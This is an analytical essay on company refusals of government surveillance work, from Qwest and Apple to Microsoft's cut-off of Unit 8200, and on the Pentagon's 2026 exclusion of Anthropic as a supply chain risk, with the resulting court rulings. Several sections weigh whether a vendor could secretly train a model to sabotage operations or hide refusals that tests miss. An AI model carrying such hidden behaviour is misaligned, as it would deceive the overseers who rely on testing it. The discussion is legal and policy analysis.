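Technology companies had refused to help with government surveillance several times before Anthropic refused. The outcome depended largely on what the government wanted from them. If a company holds records that the government wants, a court can often order it to hand them over. If the government wants to buy a product, the company can usually decline, and the government looks for another seller. A company that has already sold a service can withdraw it only if the contract allows.

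### Phone records, emails and a locked iPhone

Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the NSA asked large American phone companies for records of their customers' calls. President George W. Bush had authorised the programme without court approval. Qwest, which provided local service to 14 million customers in the West and Northwest, declined to take part. Its lawyers suggested that the NSA apply to the secret court that oversees surveillance under FISA, and the NSA reportedly answered that the court might not agree. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, concluded that the requests violated the privacy requirements of the Telecommunications Act, according to a statement from his lawyer that CBS News reported. Anthropic, by contrast, objected to uses that may well be legal.

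The NSA's programme continued without Qwest. In a 2009 draft report, which Edward Snowden later leaked, the NSA's inspector general referred to the companies by letter. Companies A and B sent the agency their call records every hour or every day until the programme ended. Company E's chief executive agreed to supply records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company E may be Qwest, which served Utah. If so, Qwest came closer to cooperating than Nacchio's lawyer suggested.

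The draft also describes a provider that was already helping but became nervous after The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. The provider told the NSA that it would prefer a court order to a presidential request, and the surveillance court signed one in May 2006. The order gave the NSA essentially the same access to phone records, with no break in collection, but limited how many people could use them and required more reporting to the Justice Department.

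In 2008 Congress granted immunity from customer lawsuits to the companies that had helped with government surveillance, leaving them no worse off than the companies that had refused. In 2015, two years after Snowden disclosed the bulk collection of domestic call records, Congress ended it.

While appealing a conviction for insider trading, Nacchio later claimed that the NSA and other agencies had punished Qwest by denying it contracts after he turned down a request on 27 February 2001 (ABC News, *Ex-Qwest CEO*, 2007). That was more than six months before the attacks, and Savage argues in *Solving the mystery of Qwest* (2015) that it was a separate request, which probably concerned foreign calls passing through American networks. The claim of punishment remains unproven, and it helped Nacchio's defence because he said he had been counting on those contracts when he predicted the company's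 earnings.

Yahoo had less room to refuse, because Congress had authorised the demand. The Protect America Act of 2007 allowed the government to order companies to help monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo argued that the orders were unconstitutional. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*, the surveillance court found them lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply. The Justice Department asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day if Yahoo refused, and the company complied in May 2008, according to a press account that Talking Biz News quotes. Yahoo lost its appeal that August.

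The government could not get the messages in Yahoo's accounts from any other company, so it compelled Yahoo to supply them. The public could not judge the argument for years because the legal briefs were not released until September 2014, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Losing may have discouraged Yahoo from trying again. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence in 2015, partly because its executives thought they would lose a challenge. Yahoo called the report misleading.

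Apple had a stronger legal position, because no statute clearly required what the FBI wanted. In February 2016 a judge ordered the company to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have to write software that let the FBI guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple replied that the Act did not let a court force a company to create a tool that would endanger all its customers. A judge in Brooklyn accepted a similar argument in a drug case the same month.

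The FBI did not need Apple's help to open the phone. One of the bureau's hacking units knew of an outside vendor whose method for opening it was already 90 per cent complete, but the unit heard about the problem less than a week before prosecutors went to court, according to Fortune (2018). The vendor finished in mid-March. Prosecutors told the court on 28 March that the FBI had opened the phone, according to the inspector general's report posted by The Black Vault (2018).

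Some officials apparently wanted a precedent as much as the data. An FBI executive said the bureau had regarded Farook's phone as "the poster child case" for its wider fight over encryption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018). The head of the bureau's cryptographic unit was frustrated that the case ended because the vendor unlocked the phone. The phone contained only information about Farook's work.

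Apple never wrote the software, and it still encrypts iPhones by default. Police open many of them with tools from companies such as Cellebrite, but they need the phone in hand, and a tool may stop working once Apple fixes the flaw it exploits. The FBI got into Farook's phone without Apple's help, but Apple's refusal helped keep such searches slow and expensive.

### Social media feeds, drone video and face recognition

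In 2016, Twitter told Dataminr to stop providing its alert service to US intelligence agencies after they had tried it. Dataminr, in which Twitter owned about 5 per cent, received every public tweet as it appeared and sent clients alerts about breaking events. Twitter said its data agreements had never allowed sales for surveillance. A former deputy director of the NSA called it hypocritical to sell the data to businesses but not to the government. Agencies could still read public tweets, as anyone could, but they lost a quick way to search all of them.

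That October, the ACLU's Northern California branch published records showing that another monitoring company, Geofeedia, had advertised its product to police as a way to follow protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off its access to their data, and Geofeedia soon laid off about half its staff. The platforms could do this much damage because nobody else could supply their users' posts in bulk.

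Some of the monitoring later returned as "news alerts". In 2020 Dataminr sent police alerts about the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, drawing partly on tweets, according to The Intercept. Dataminr and Twitter maintained that news alerts were not surveillance. Twitter, now called X, kept its ban after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and Dataminr kept selling alerts to government agencies. OpenAI's published contract terms also use the word "surveillance" without defining it.

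Google's refusal in 2018 directly affected the Pentagon, though it concerned video from drones abroad rather than records about Americans. Under Project Maven, Google was helping to build software that recognised people and vehicles in the video. After journalists revealed its role that March, thousands of employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It was free to decline because the government cannot ordinarily require a company to sign a new contract.

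The Pentagon gave Google's Maven work to other companies. Palantir took over much of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven work. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, the platform on which the military later ran Claude. Google also published principles in 2018 that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those restrictions in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

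In June 2020, during the George Floyd protests, three companies announced limits on face recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to US police departments and promised not to until a national law governed the technology.

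As that last remark suggests, the companies gave up little by refusing. Police departments could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which has copied billions of photographs from the internet. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police.

The three policies largely remain in force, but they are narrower than they first sounded. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021 and does not appear to have lifted it. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images and video. Amazon did not consider this a breach. IBM won a British government contract in 2023 for a system that includes face matching. Microsoft tightened its rules in 2024 by forbidding US police to use its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Congress has still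 not passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's action in September 2025 is the closest precedent for an AI vendor that discovers a customer breaking its terms. Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit began in 2022, after concluding that its own computers could not hold a whole population's calls, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). A Guardian report carried in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, in a data centre in the Netherlands. Officers, whose internal slogan was "A million calls an hour", could play back and analyse the calls.

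Microsoft's first investigation missed this. According to Fortune, the company said in May 2025 that it had found "no evidence" that the Israeli military had broken its terms, but conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian and two partner outlets described the archive. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second investigation.

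Microsoft's legal ground was its standard terms, which prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Israel's defence ministry had accepted those terms in an ordinary commercial contract. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* explains that neither its staff nor the law firm opened the ministry's files. They examined Microsoft's own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought, and found support for parts of the Guardian's account. On 25 September the company disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which had drawn on sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

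An AI vendor that has promised not to read an agency's prompts could investigate in the same way. A bill for 10,000 long, similar requests in one day would not show their contents, but it could help confirm a journalist's or employee's account. Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records in May, though, when it found nothing, so it seems to have needed an outsider to tell it what to look for.

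The surveillance probably continued elsewhere. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the calls to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Berger cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said they had backed up the data beforehand and suffered no operational damage. The officials had reason to play down any loss, but no published evidence contradicts them.

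Israel had also prepared for a refusal in its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Nimbus. The contract forbids the companies to cut off Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of service, according to leaked documents described by The Wire. A company that did so would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google denies evading its legal obligations and says that its acceptable use policy governs the contract. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can include a usage policy and still take away the vendor's right to suspend service when the customer breaks it, much as GSA's terms do in the United States.

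Microsoft lost business over its decision. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Israeli defence units had moved a large part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026. The defence ministry's contract is up for renewal at the end of this year, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) described the company's local image in August as "at a low". Microsoft would have lost some of this business anyway, because it had already lost the Nimbus tender and civilian ministries were switching too.

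Microsoft has nevertheless kept its policy. In autumn 2025 it gave employees a way to report concerns anonymously, and in June 2026 it announced stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Globes had reported that people at headquarters suspected local managers were not fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers at the Pentagon could face a similar conflict if they learn of a forbidden use but are not allowed to tell OpenAI about it.

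Berger welcomes companies' power to stop abusive surveillance but worries about how they will use it. He asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should also object when an agency uses Word or Excel for the same work. He also warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if suppliers often cut them off. Israel's move to Amazon and Google suggests a milder response, in which agencies keep buying from private companies but choose those that have agreed by contract not to cut them off.

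### Why some refusals lasted

| What the company refused | Who supplied it instead | What happened to the surveillance | The refusal in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest: call records | Other phone companies | Continued until Congress acted in 2015 | Another company bought Qwest in 2011 |
| Yahoo: customers' messages | Nobody | Continued under court order | Overruled in 2008 |
| Apple: software to unlock an iPhone | An outside vendor | Continued, one phone at a time | Stands |
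| Twitter: feeds for surveillance | Dataminr's news alerts and other monitoring companies | Shrank, then partly returned | Stood on paper after the 2022 sale |
| Google: analysis of drone video | Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft | Grew | Abandoned |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: face recognition for police | Clearview AI, NEC and others | Continued, except where laws restricted it | Largely stands |
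| Microsoft: cloud services for Unit 8200 | Reportedly Amazon | Apparently moved | Stands |

None of these refusals ended a surveillance programme by itself. Apple's has had the most lasting effect, largely because the company built it into the product. An agency that wants to read an iPhone has to defeat the encryption, even if it disagrees with Apple's policy. Google only pledged to limit what it would sell, and its managers could withdraw that pledge.

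The cases of Geofeedia and face recognition show why it matters who joins a refusal. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter controlled data that Geofeedia could not get elsewhere, so their refusals nearly ruined it. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were larger and better known than the companies selling face recognition to police, but police did not depend on them. A joint refusal works only if it includes the suppliers that the agency would otherwise turn to. However, an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer can violate antitrust law.

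Outsiders usually prompted the companies to act. Journalists exposed Google's part in Maven and the archive on Azure, and the ACLU obtained Geofeedia's messages to police through public records requests. Employees then pressured Google and Microsoft. Such exposure and pressure are less likely when an American agency uses a model on a classified network, where an employee who talks to a journalist may go to prison.

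Laws have lasted better than most company policies because they still apply when an agency changes suppliers. A 2021 Maine law prohibits most government use of face recognition, whichever company supplies it, with exceptions for investigating serious crimes. An Illinois privacy statute from 2008 led Clearview to agree in a 2022 settlement not to sell its database to police in that state for five years. Like companies, legislatures can relax their restrictions. Virginia severely restricted police face recognition in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later.

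There is little evidence that company refusals lead to laws limiting surveillance. The public learned in 2006 that Qwest had declined to supply phone records, but Congress acted only after Snowden leaked the court order and an appeals court ruled against the programme. Amazon gave Congress a year to regulate face recognition, and more than six years later Congress has not done so.

### Whether advanced AI is harder to replace

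Anthropic had more bargaining power in February 2026 than Google had in 2018, because the military was already using Claude on classified networks and officials admitted it would be hard to replace quickly. The Pentagon still found another supplier the same day. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, on terms that let it do most or all of what the law allows.

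Getting the replacements to work took longer than signing the contracts. OpenAI signed in February, for example, but the Pentagon did not add one of OpenAI's products to the list of approved unclassified tools until 31 August. Claude was therefore hard to replace in large part because it had security approvals and was built into Palantir's software. A competitor can obtain both with time and the Pentagon's help, so these advantages delay a substitute by months.

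Claude may also have been better at some specialised work, but an agency only needs a model that is good enough for the task. Profiling people from purchased records is not very demanding for a current model. A model that makes some mistakes can still be useful to an agency that tolerates them or has analysts check the output.

Even if every leading American vendor refused, the agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and the Pentagon would be reluctant to use those, but American companies, including OpenAI, also publish open-weight models. Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US defence agencies use its Llama models.

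Suppose vendors' refusals forced the agency in the earlier example to use a weaker model for its profiles of 10,000 protesters, and analysts had to spend 15 minutes checking each profile instead of five. At the prices assumed before, the project would cost about $252,000 instead of $85,000, which is still about one-sixteenth of what it would cost to have analysts write the profiles. About 15 analysts could finish the checks in a month, while doing all the work by hand in that time would take 240. The agency would need a few more people, who might object, but the refusals would probably not make it give up the project.

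A leading model is harder to replace for more difficult work, such as finding a hidden network in years of intercepted messages in several languages, or running a long investigation with little supervision. Open models will probably handle some of this work within a year or two, but by then agencies may want whatever the newest closed models can do. A leading vendor can therefore keep some leverage as long as it stays ahead and its closest competitors also refuse the work.

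When few companies can supply what the government wants, it also has a reason to compel them. It compelled Yahoo because nobody else had the messages, and it dropped its case against Apple once another company could open the phone. The Pentagon's threat in February to invoke the Defense Production Act made sense only if Claude was difficult to replace.

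## What the government may do to a vendor that refuses

When Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses of Claude, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. It had also threatened to use a third statute to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The table ranks the government's main options from the firmest legal basis to the weakest.

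| Option | Legal basis | Main limits | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose another supplier | A buyer's ordinary freedom to choose | Competition rules and the First Amendment | Nobody disputed it |
| End the contract | The contract's termination terms | Money owed and the First Amendment | Anthropic offered to help with the switch |
| Exclude the vendor as a supply chain risk | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 or 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The risk must fit the statute, and milder measures must be unavailable | One court upheld it under § 4713 and another set it aside under § 3252 |
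| Compel the vendor to supply | Defense Production Act | May not cover new terms or a new product | The Pentagon only threatened it |
| Bar contractors from all dealings with the vendor | None | Not applicable | A court set it aside |

### Choosing another supplier or ending the contract

The government can choose its suppliers much as a private company can, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Congress limits that freedom mainly by requiring agencies to hold fair competitions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but she called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to pick its AI vendor. An agency can usually end an existing contract and pay the vendor what it owes.

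Either step becomes unlawful if the government takes it to punish speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier in Kansas said a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such reprisals, although courts must also weigh the government's interests as a customer. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether an agency could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that earlier cases had barred agencies from doing so.

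A vendor that loses work for refusing a contract term has a much weaker claim than one that loses it for criticising the government, since the term is part of what the agency is buying. An agency that wants a model for every lawful use can reject one whose vendor allows only some of them. But vendors often refuse and criticise at the same time, so a court has to work out why the vendor lost the work.

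The government normally uses debarment to shut a company out of all federal contracts. To debar a company, the government needs a cause, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and must give the company notice and a chance to respond. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Refusing a term during negotiations is not a listed cause. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the Pentagon turned to a rarely used statute instead of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

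### The two supply chain statutes

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon exposed to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons.

The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology purchases. The Department of Homeland Security could therefore try to use it against a vendor that refused to let immigration officers profile protesters.

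Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must then notify Congress. Hegseth invoked both statutes on 3 March. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court because Congress requires cases under § 4713 to be brought in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

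That court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen Henderson, an appointee of George H. W. Bush, dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages of both opinions.

| | Lin, 27 August (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September (§ 4713) |
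|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the statute is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Training of new models | The Pentagon tests each one and decides when to use it | Anthropic shapes each one, which creates a risk |
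| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could make a "clean break" |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

### Whether an open restriction is manipulation

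Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary, argued in the memorandum behind the designations that Anthropic's terms gave the company "an operational veto", and that this alone met the definition in § 3252. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as covering hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on particular terms.

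The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusion under § 3252, because § 4713 is worded more broadly. It held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude if it shapes the model to deny the Pentagon some function. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, since the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

The wording gives the majority some support. The older statute requires an adversary, while Congress chose "any person" for the newer one. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice.

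Henderson relied on the common rule that a word in a list should be interpreted in light of the words around it. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it to mean only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

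Her reading seems better to me, largely because I see no clear limit to the majority's. Software companies routinely prevent customers from doing things they have not paid for. For example, the US Navy agreed in its licence with Bitmanagement to use a program that would block users beyond the permitted number. Blocking those extra users denies them a function, so the majority's reading could make an ordinary licence limit a supply chain risk. An agency would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security, but courts usually defer to such findings.

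In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's record describes different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that contractors now face more uncertainty.

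### How the courts treated training

In his declaration of 17 March, Michael repeated his warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, but a second declaration a week later covered only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government had conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin gave little weight to the remaining fear that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to work against the Pentagon. The government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests of new versions would miss a hidden change. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so there was no immediate danger.

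The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had no "kill switch" but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas made the same point at the hearing in May, saying everyone knew the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and that it would be "totally different" from the current one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

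The majority has a point about testing, since tests can miss rare refusals and a developer could hide one by limiting it to unusual situations. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models, which the Pentagon is buying. Anthropic differed from them in the restrictions it had openly requested. A company planning to sabotage its model in secret would have had more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

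### Retaliation and notice

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

Lin found that Anthropic had proved its case. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the company's "risk level" rose during the talks, partly because it was dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth publicly accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Before that, the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without treating them as a security risk, and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

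The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The two courts judged different actions, so both could be partly right. Lin considered the president's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. The vendor's refusal of a contract term is a plausible reason to remove Claude from Pentagon systems, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for its own payroll.

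Lin also relied on timing, since the government acted the day after Amodei publicly refused. This is weaker evidence than the memorandum, because Hegseth had set the deadline three days earlier and had threatened the designation only if Anthropic did not agree. That ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation. But the government also told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company.

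The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to see the accusations and answer them before the government acted, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It added that any breach of the statute's notice rule was harmless, because Anthropic later submitted its objections and Hegseth rejected them on 3 June.

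The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months. In March, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court refused in April because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" and because it considered the harm to one company "relatively contained".

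Lin found other procedural faults. Hegseth wrote that milder measures were unavailable, but there was no discussion of any in the record or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

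The D.C. Circuit majority was more lenient about milder measures under § 4713. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every way each prime contractor might use Claude. The Pentagon could have avoided that slow inquiry by banning Claude from weapons and intelligence systems first and reviewing office software later.

### Where the rulings leave Anthropic

Because the exclusion under § 4713 stands, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. MeriTalk reported in April, after a similar split between the courts at an earlier stage, that contractors could still use Claude in their other work and that other agencies could still buy it. The defence secretary must review the exclusion each year under § 4713.

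On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts grant few such requests. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

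In California, Lin's preliminary order suspended the measures in March, and the government appealed in April. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Published accounts do not make clear whether the government has appealed the August judgment. Lin refused to delay her permanent order even for a week, because the government had complied with the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm.

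Her order does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and she did not accept all of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and found too little evidence that five agencies, including NASA and the health department, had made final decisions to drop Claude.

Some officials were still willing to work with Anthropic. On 17 April, less than two months after the president's order, Amodei and senior White House staff discussed working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Around that time, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin thought such cooperation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

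### Compelling a vendor to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of others. In 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so the government can use the Act for more than military supplies. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

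The Act works best when a company already sells what the government wants. The regulations for these orders normally let a supplier reject one if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold Claude without one. The Pentagon could have replied that the policy was negotiable, because Anthropic had already dropped most of the restrictions for national security customers.

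A demand to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify, because it would require Anthropic to create a new product. In its 2016 dispute with the FBI, Apple argued that forcing it to write software would also compel it to speak, violating the First Amendment, but the case ended before a higher court could decide. Retraining might not have been necessary, though. Claude was already running on Pentagon systems, where Anthropic could not enforce its ban on mass surveillance, so the Pentagon mainly needed to be released from its promise to follow the ban. A statute about accepting and prioritising orders probably does not let the government cancel such a promise.

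The president also cannot fill gaps in the Act by declaring an emergency. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ordered President Truman to return the country's steel mills, which he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can remove a use restriction from an AI contract. If it can, an agency could obtain a model for lawful bulk surveillance even if every vendor refused to sell one for that purpose.

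### Barring contractors from dealing with the vendor

On 27 February, Hegseth announced that no company that does business with the US military may conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This prohibition went much further than either supply chain statute allows. The Pentagon can keep an excluded product out of the systems it buys, but § 3252 does not let it control a contractor's unrelated work. For example, an aircraft manufacturer might have to remove Claude from a targeting system but could still use it to answer customers' emails.

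The government conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, because he lacked the authority to order it. She instead read the ban as written, because he had made it effective immediately and never withdrawn it, and the government's lawyers had declined to agree to an order against it.

Even an unlawful ban can hurt a vendor's business. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue this year.

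The exclusion that survived, though lawful, could also deter some of the private business that Hegseth had no power to forbid. A large contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

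### Whether stronger enforcement increases the risk

Anthropic defended itself partly by showing that it had little control over its models once they were deployed, and Lin relied on this. But that lack of control also left Anthropic unable to enforce its ban on mass surveillance. A vendor with more control would have a more effective restriction, but might have more trouble denying that it could interfere with the government's systems.

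Neither court decided this, so the table is an inference from their reasoning.

| How the vendor restricts surveillance | Could it stop the agency? | Risk of exclusion on Lin's reading | Risk on the D.C. Circuit's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term only | No | Low | Moderate, because the vendor still trains future models |
| Refusals trained into the model and disclosed | Sometimes | Low | Higher |
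| Filter that the vendor runs and has disclosed | Often | Low | Highest among open methods |
| Hidden refusals or a secret way to disable the model | Possibly | High | High |

Under Lin's reading, a vendor that tells an agency what its model will refuse, and lets the agency test the model, is not committing sabotage. Disclosure helps the vendor less under the majority's reading, because a filter that blocks a lawful request denies the agency a function regardless of the vendor's motives or openness. A vendor that wants to stay in the supply chain then has an incentive to rely on contract terms it cannot enforce.

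The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI complicates this inference. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its filters and can update them, which would give it more control over a deployed system than Anthropic had. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it announced Anthropic's designation. Technical control evidently does not lead to exclusion if the vendor has accepted "all lawful purposes" and officials trust it. An agency head doesn't have to use § 4713 to exclude every supplier that fits the definition.

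That discretion would matter in a later dispute. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocked the Pentagon from profiling 10,000 protesters, and officials insisted that the work was lawful. They could cite the filter as proof that OpenAI was denying them a function. OpenAI could answer that the Pentagon had agreed to the filter in the contract, and that changing the filter's settings would be less intrusive than excluding the company. This answer is reasonable, but it might push OpenAI towards an arrangement like Google's, in which Google reportedly adjusts its filters when the government asks.

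A vendor could reduce the risk by leaving enforcement to an independent auditor with security clearances, because the vendor would then have no power to shut off the system that it could misuse. The agency would still have to agree.

### Dependable tools and private vetoes

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His complaint is strongest on dependability. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and cannot easily replace it mid-operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the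 president and the public.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on clear terms, a long notice period before a vendor can withdraw, and a second supplier, and to refuse a model whose restrictions it cannot accept. Hegseth told Amodei that he found Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. If he had simply switched to one of them, a court would have had little to decide.

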